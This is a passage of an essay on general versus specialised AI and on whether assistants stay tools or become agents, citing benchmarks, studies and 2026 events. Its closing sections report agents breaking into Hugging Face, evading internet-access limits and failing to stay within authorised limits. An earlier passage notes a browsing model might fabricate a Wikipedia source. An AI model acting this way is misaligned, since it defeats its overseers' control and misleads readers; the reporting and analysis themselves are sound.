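| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Experts translated the problems; up to three days per problem |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary language; 4.5-hour sessions; official graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Ordinary language; 4.5-hour sessions; graders chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Entries from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 | Fixed time limit; official graders |
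| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | 42 | An investor's own test, with AI graders |

The 2026 scores come from The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents graded the last four, so those results are less certain.

The table compares systems from different years, so it doesn't show that general systems have overtaken specialised ones. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs that Lean could check. In 2026, Axiom Math, another specialist, and the general models all received full marks, so the Olympiad has become too easy to show which approach is better.

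The general models of 2025 also had some specialised help. Luong and Lockhart's team gave Gemini extra training in theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. *MathArena* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems, and they scored below 40 per cent.

AlphaProof in turn relied on general models. Four of the 2024 problems required an answer as well as a proof, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest hundreds of candidate answers for AlphaProof to test. A version of Gemini had also translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for training. The main stage of training took the equivalent of about 4,000 chips running for 20 days, which Hubert and colleagues thought was beyond most university groups.

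Specialisation has another drawback in mathematics, because somebody has to design a language for the subject. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that their program's language could express 88 per cent of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 per cent. But a specialised prover like AlphaProof has the advantage that Lean can check every proof it writes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) points out that checking and choosing between solutions was also important for the general models, which had to do it without Lean's guarantee of correctness.

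### Bloomberg builds its own model

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text came from Bloomberg's archive of financial documents and the rest from general sources. The model beat other openly documented models of similar size on financial tasks.

Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared Bloomberg's published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. They also included results from much smaller programs that researchers had trained for each test. The scores below are approximate percentages.

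| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small program trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 did much better than BloombergGPT on the questions, which require several steps of reading and arithmetic. On the two simpler tasks, the narrowest programs did best by a wide margin. They were also far cheaper to run, so a bank that needs to sort millions of headlines has little reason to pay for GPT-4. BloombergGPT cost much more than a program for one task but reasoned less well than a larger general model.

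### Medical exams and medical work

Medicine shows a similar pattern on written questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5 per cent on a set of American licensing questions in 2023. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 without any extra medical training, by showing it similar questions with worked answers and combining several attempts at each question. This method used more computing per question than asking once.

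In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing each medical model against the general model it was built from. Both had the same starting point, but the medical version had extra training on medical text. It was better in about 12 per cent of comparisons, no different in half, and worse in 38 per cent.

In December 2025, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues tested two products sold to doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 medical licensing questions, OpenEvidence scored about 90 per cent and UpToDate Expert AI about 88, while GPT-5, a general model, scored about 96. The clinical products search the medical literature and cite it, which earns no marks on a multiple-choice exam. Companies have since released stronger general models and may also have improved the clinical products.

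Exams are a poor measure of usefulness, however, and some of the best evidence from real clinics is for specialised software. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using a program that only reads mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists, with 44 per cent less reading. The final results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggests that the program wasn't causing doctors to miss dangerous tumours.

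The closest equivalent for a general model is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. An assistant based on GPT-4o commented on clinicians' notes and warned them about possible mistakes, across a wider variety of complaints than a specialised mammogram program could have helped with. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment, but patients didn't report a clear difference in how they felt afterwards.

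### What assistants add to ordinary work

General assistants are most useful for work that nobody would build a separate program for. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks in 2023, and those with ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster and produced better work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant, and found that the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. New staff gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The assistant was a general language model with further training on support conversations, so this result is as much evidence for adapting general systems to particular jobs as for leaving them general.

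Skilled people working on familiar material can gain less from AI, or even lose time. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

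METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI. The estimate for newly recruited programmers was only 4 per cent, and neither result clearly ruled out the possibility of no speedup. Many participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was.

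Even a large gain on individual tasks may not show up in the economy. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but average pay and hours had hardly changed, and the data ruled out effects larger than about 2 per cent. Pay isn't the same as output, since workers may have used the time to do better work or take longer breaks. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with claims that chatbots had transformed office work by then.

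### Amplifying people or replacing them

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that AGI would be a clear milestone, expected results like these. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They meant this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. For them, "normal" technologies included ones as important as electricity and the internet.

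In his 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used programming to illustrate his main argument, that AI will change the economy in slow stages. First models improve, then companies turn them into products such as coding agents, and then programmers learn to use these well. In the last and slowest stage, whole organisations change how they work, and he thought this had barely begun even in software.

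When factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine but left the rest of the building unchanged, which brought little benefit. It took them about forty years to realise they could put power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expected AI agents to be equally disappointing as "drop-in replacements" for employees.

AlphaFold fits this account, since basic research changed within three years while drug research apparently had yet to change. The slow stage therefore affects specialised tools as well as general ones. But a theory that predicts small effects now and large ones later is hard to test now. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that many readers found the core of the thesis almost tautological, and they themselves called it a very weak claim. The prediction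 that change will take decades is much stronger, and a few years of modest results can't confirm it.

Narayanan also discussed in his keynote how people should prepare for AI. Someone who expects AI to replace them may try to make money quickly before their skills lose their value. Narayanan expected AI to amplify people, so he recommended building skills that complement it, including judgement and taste. He warned that anyone who chose money and turned out to be wrong would have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. His advice depends on his forecast being right, because someone who follows it could spend years on a skill that a machine then makes worthless. He made an exception for a sharp break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

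### What equal money might have bought

General models have won many direct comparisons, but their developers spent far more. Bloomberg used about 1.3 million hours of processor time to train BloombergGPT, which would cost $2.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, roughly forty times as much, and nobody knows how well BloombergGPT would have done with that budget.

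There are reasons to doubt that it would have caught up. Bloomberg had already used much of its financial archive, and the supply of past financial news is fixed, so a larger model would have needed more general text, making it less specialised. Jeong's medical comparisons also suggest that specialised text adds little once a model has been trained on a wide range of text, although the medical models received only a modest amount of extra training.

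The two kinds of investment are also hard to separate. AlphaProof depended on spending on general models because it used Gemini to translate its training problems, and Gemini had more good proofs to learn from because of earlier spending on mathematics. Anyone calculating the investment in AlphaFold would have to decide whether to include the $13 billion worth of experiments in the Protein Data Bank.

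Nilsson's argument about the labour of building specialised systems also applies to money, because a general model's cost is spread over many uses. If a $100 million model is useful in 1,000 occupations, it costs $100,000 per occupation. A company could therefore reasonably choose the general model even if a specialised system would do each job better.

Researchers would have to give a specialised team and a general team the same budget and data for the same subject, then test both systems in actual work, to find out what breadth itself contributes. The experiment would need to cover many subjects, because testing only one would give the general team no credit for everything else its system could do. That would make it extremely expensive. Companies have the strongest reason to pay for specialised systems where a single answer is valuable and easy to check, as with a protein's shape or tomorrow's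 wind.

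## Can assistants remain tools?

A company that uses AI has to decide how much of the work to hand over. With a weather model, the person who reads the forecast makes every decision, while a coding agent can change a program itself. Researchers who study how people use computers were already arguing about this choice in the 1990s.

### Sliders or delegates

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

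Shneiderman wanted people to control software directly, by pointing at things on a screen and seeing the result within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to remove long films or unwanted genres, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. Shneiderman thought people who could see all the possibilities would feel in control and therefore take responsibility for their decisions.

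He also thought people would notice patterns that nobody had programmed an agent to look for. One display of 4,700 young offenders showed odd lines of dots that looked like a bug but were real cases that one county had brought in on the same day for drug possession.

Maes wanted programs that learn a person's interests and keep working while the person does something else. Her group's Kasbah system let the owner of a CD tell an agent to sell it within two months, asking for $12 and accepting no less than $9. She argued that the web changed too quickly to show on a display, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people have to delegate. She said she wouldn't repair her own car even if its engine had a perfect interface.

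At the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking photographs with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because he didn't know where in the frame the camera focused. Shneiderman thought that he, the photographer and the manufacturer might share the blame. The same question of blame arises when an AI agent makes a mistake, though the consequences may be more serious.

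By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman largely agreed. Maes said that agents should complement well-designed displays and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted programs that adapt out of sight, as long as the part the user sees stays predictable. But Maes had deliberately chosen tasks in which mistakes would do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. They did not settle what would happen once people could make money by delegating riskier work.

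### Why agents might win

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools, partly for commercial reasons. A tool has to wait for a person, and that delay matters more as software gets faster.

Suppose software spends nine hours on a job and a person then spends one hour checking the result. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, its share falls to about five minutes, but the whole job still takes about 65 minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole process. A company could finish the job in about five minutes by removing the person.

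A person can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Gwern accepted that laws and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the commercial pressure to remain.

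The second reason is that a program can learn more if it chooses what to compute, look up and try. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees. To get within one degree, it would need results from about a thousand evenly spaced tests that someone ran in advance. If it chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and needs ten.

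Gwern described similar gains at several levels. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep calculating, and which examples to learn from. It can also help design another network. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, but it became better than any person only after playing against itself.

Gwern also argued more generally that an agent should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose not to act. This argument compares only the best results each could achieve, so it doesn't show which would do more damage when it went wrong.

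The commercial argument is the stronger of the two. The argument about learning relies on a sense of "action" so broad that it includes a network giving extra weight to one word of a sentence, which changes nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo had to make moves to learn, but once trained, it could be used just to suggest moves to a human player. Developers can therefore get many of these benefits and still sell a tool. The exceptions are tasks in which the program has to try things in the real world to find out what works.

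### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could have general AI without building a general agent. He expected companies to develop a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover everything an AGI could do. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

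A system built for a limited task can still have broad knowledge. A translation program may need to know a great deal about the world, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Services can also check one another. For example, one could propose a design, and others, built separately, could compete to find its faults.

Drexler also argued that human slowness creates little competitive pressure to let machines make strategic decisions. People can guide and monitor work without taking part in every step, and a company that spends a day choosing a plan and a year carrying it out would save less than 0.3 per cent of its time by automating the choice. The argument is weaker in finance or cyber defence, where people may have to make important decisions in seconds.

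Critics doubted that services could compete with a single system. Many tasks don't divide neatly. Someone summarising a complicated theory, for instance, has to keep all of it in mind while writing each paragraph. Systems that learn a task as a whole have often beaten systems whose parts people designed separately. If one service has to choose and combine all the others, it may also need the broad knowledge and long-term planning that would make it the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

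Drexler conceded from the start that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought that advanced services would make AGI easier to build, and that someone would probably build it unless others prevented it.

Language models have since weakened his case. He had expected separate systems for different jobs, but one model can translate, summarise and write programs. He acknowledged in 2023 that this significantly undercut his argument that a single general system would be harder to build. Many companies nonetheless use the models in the way he described, giving each copy a defined job and a short list of permissions.

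### From searching to acting

The first step towards today's agents was an attempt to build a better answer engine. In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a simple text browser. It gave one command at a time, for example to search, open a link or save a quotation. When it had found enough, it wrote an answer with references.

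WebGPT learned to browse by imitating people using the same browser. The team then had it attempt each question 64 times and used a second model trained on people's preferences to pick the best answer. Judges preferred the selected answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time.

WebGPT was a tool to its readers, because it gave them text and sources. But it produced that text by carrying out a series of actions towards a goal, much as Gwern had predicted. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that training could reinforce this.

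Later systems could use more kinds of software.

| Date | System | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Search, follow links and write an answer |
| February 2023 | Toolformer (Meta) | Decide when to call a calculator, a calendar or a search program |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Use other companies' services, such as travel and grocery sites |
| October 2024 | Claude's "computer use" (Anthropic) | Operate ordinary programs by viewing the screen, clicking and typing |
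| February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Read sources for 5 to 30 minutes, then write a report |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Browse, run programs and fill in forms, with requests for approval before important actions |

Tools turned into agents gradually. A program that can open a web page needs only a little more access to submit a form on it. OpenAI's deep research was still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but it used much the same abilities as the agent the company released five months later.

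The jobs also got longer. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had worked for seven hours on a programming task for the Japanese company Rakuten. But more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

### What people ask for and what developers install

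In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities used a program to classify a large sample of messages by what the user wanted.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Share in late June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information or advice | 49% | 52% |
| Doing, or having ChatGPT produce something | 40% | 35% |
| Expressing, with no clear request | 11% | 14% |

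Asking had grown faster than doing over the previous year. Among messages about work, doing was more common, at 56 per cent, but most of those were requests to write or edit text, so "doing" in this study rarely meant acting in the outside world. Someone who asks for a draft email usually still reads it and decides whether to send it.

The study covered only consumer accounts and ended before the ChatGPT agent came out. It left out companies that connect models directly to their own software, where agents are most common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) offers better evidence on those companies.

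Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. He used a language model to sort them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and people checked a sample of the results.

Tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Monthly downloads of all tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so tools that only read or analyse were also downloaded far more often, even though their share fell.

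Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. Most action tools supported jobs in which mistakes have moderate consequences, such as managing computer systems. But the number of published packages that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year. Agents were also helping to build tools for other agents, and the share of new packages with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6 to 62 per cent.

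Downloads are a rough measure, as Stein acknowledged. They count installations, not how often agents use a tool, and he could match only about a fifth of the packages to download figures. He also had to assume that people who installed a package used every tool in it equally. The data may mostly show what developers were trying out.

The two studies are compatible, since most people were using a chatbot mainly as an adviser while programmers were quickly adopting agents. Tools look dominant by number of users, though counting actions instead would favour agents, because one request from a programmer can set off hundreds of steps.

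The evidence supports Gwern's commercial argument best in programming, where testing is easy and people can usually undo mistakes. Companies have been more careful elsewhere. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68 per cent restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Agents restricted in this way are closer to Drexler's limited services than to an employee who works alone.

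### Karnofsky's forecast

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work." In a 2023 forum thread, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning language models into agents as fast as they could.

He was right about the order. The first widely used general-purpose systems answered questions and left people to act on the answers, and ChatGPT worked mainly this way for its first two years.

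He was also right that programmers could separate working out an answer from acting on it. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or control a browser. But this makes a tool less likely to remain a tool than he hoped, since a developer who wants an agent only has to add the ability to act.

The forecast that AI would remain a tool looks wrong so far. The leading companies now design and train their best models to use other software over long tasks. Someone who thinks AGI has yet to arrive could say the forecast is still open, but the systems closest to AGI are agents. Tools were the default for a few years because models weren't reliable enough to do much alone, and companies started building agents when that changed.

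### Stopping short on purpose

If tools don't last by default, people who prefer them need a way to keep them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed using the law. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow systems with one or two of these, which he called tool AI, and prevent anyone from building systems with all three.

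Aguirre's proposal would allow AlphaFold, which is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. It would also allow a chatbot that is general and fairly intelligent, as long as a person directs it. Aguirre wanted developers of systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy to be strictly liable for any harm, while safer designs would face lighter rules.

He also proposed limiting computation to 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running one. A system running at that speed would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Governments could enforce these limits through the most advanced chips, because only a few companies make them.

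Under this plan, no company has to hold back while its rivals continue, which is its main strength against competition. However, a computing limit restricts how powerful a model is, not how independently it acts, so someone could still connect a permitted model to a browser and leave it running. Better methods would also produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Liability addresses independent action more directly, since courts could examine what the system did, but only after the harm.

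The limits would also need to apply in both the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement does not restrict computing.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the same institute, addressed the problem of competition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that a race to AGI has no winner, because nobody knows how to control AGI. He concluded that each government should act in its own interest and stop its companies from building it, without waiting for a treaty. Countries could still compete to build the best tools for medicine, science and industry, and could later work together to stop anyone else from building AGI.

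The argument depends on how likely governments think they are to stay in control. Suppose a government values an AGI it controls at +100 and one it can't control at −1,000. Building an AGI makes sense only if the chance of control is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent. Two governments that agree about the stakes could make opposite choices if one put the chance at 85 per cent and the other at 95.

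A government that expects its rival to go ahead can't avoid the −1,000 by holding back, because the rival's AGI might escape control anyway. Tegmark's plan would therefore work best if both governments shared his pessimism and each knew that the other did.

Bengio's LawZero has taken a third route, building a better tool in the form of a disinterested predictor. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use it for forecasting and generating hypotheses, and companies could use it to check their agents' actions.

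LawZero's programme needs no agreement between governments. Companies could keep their agents and add its predictor as a safeguard, which is an easier proposal to accept than a ban. The predictor would still have to predict harm well enough to supervise the strongest agents, and quickly enough that companies didn't switch it off. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million, less than a third of what Altman said GPT-4 had cost. If the predictor succeeds, developers could also use it as a very good component in the kind of agents Gwern described.

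### Whether companies can hold back

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about AI companies' restraint. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

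OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tool use, which it defined broadly. The pause therefore covered the ability that turns a model into an agent. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

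OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. Both companies gave up time, and OpenAI gave up a product launch, though no law required it. But each pause followed an incident or a worrying test, and the companies wanted to make their agents safer, not to replace them with tools. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

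Rivals also kept going. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to stop, saying it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Anthropic still stopped some work voluntarily that summer, but a company loses much less by pausing for several weeks than by giving up agents for good.

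The heads of both companies seemed to recognise this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for industry coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

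On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). These measures concern how companies supervise their systems, not how much a system may do alone. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, October 2026).

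*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's publication, on 6 October, of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The public received the results but not the model, and mathematicians could check each proof before relying on it, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. This works in mathematics because a proof is useful once someone has read and checked it, but a company that wants its software repaired or its customers answered still needs a person or an AI system to do the work.
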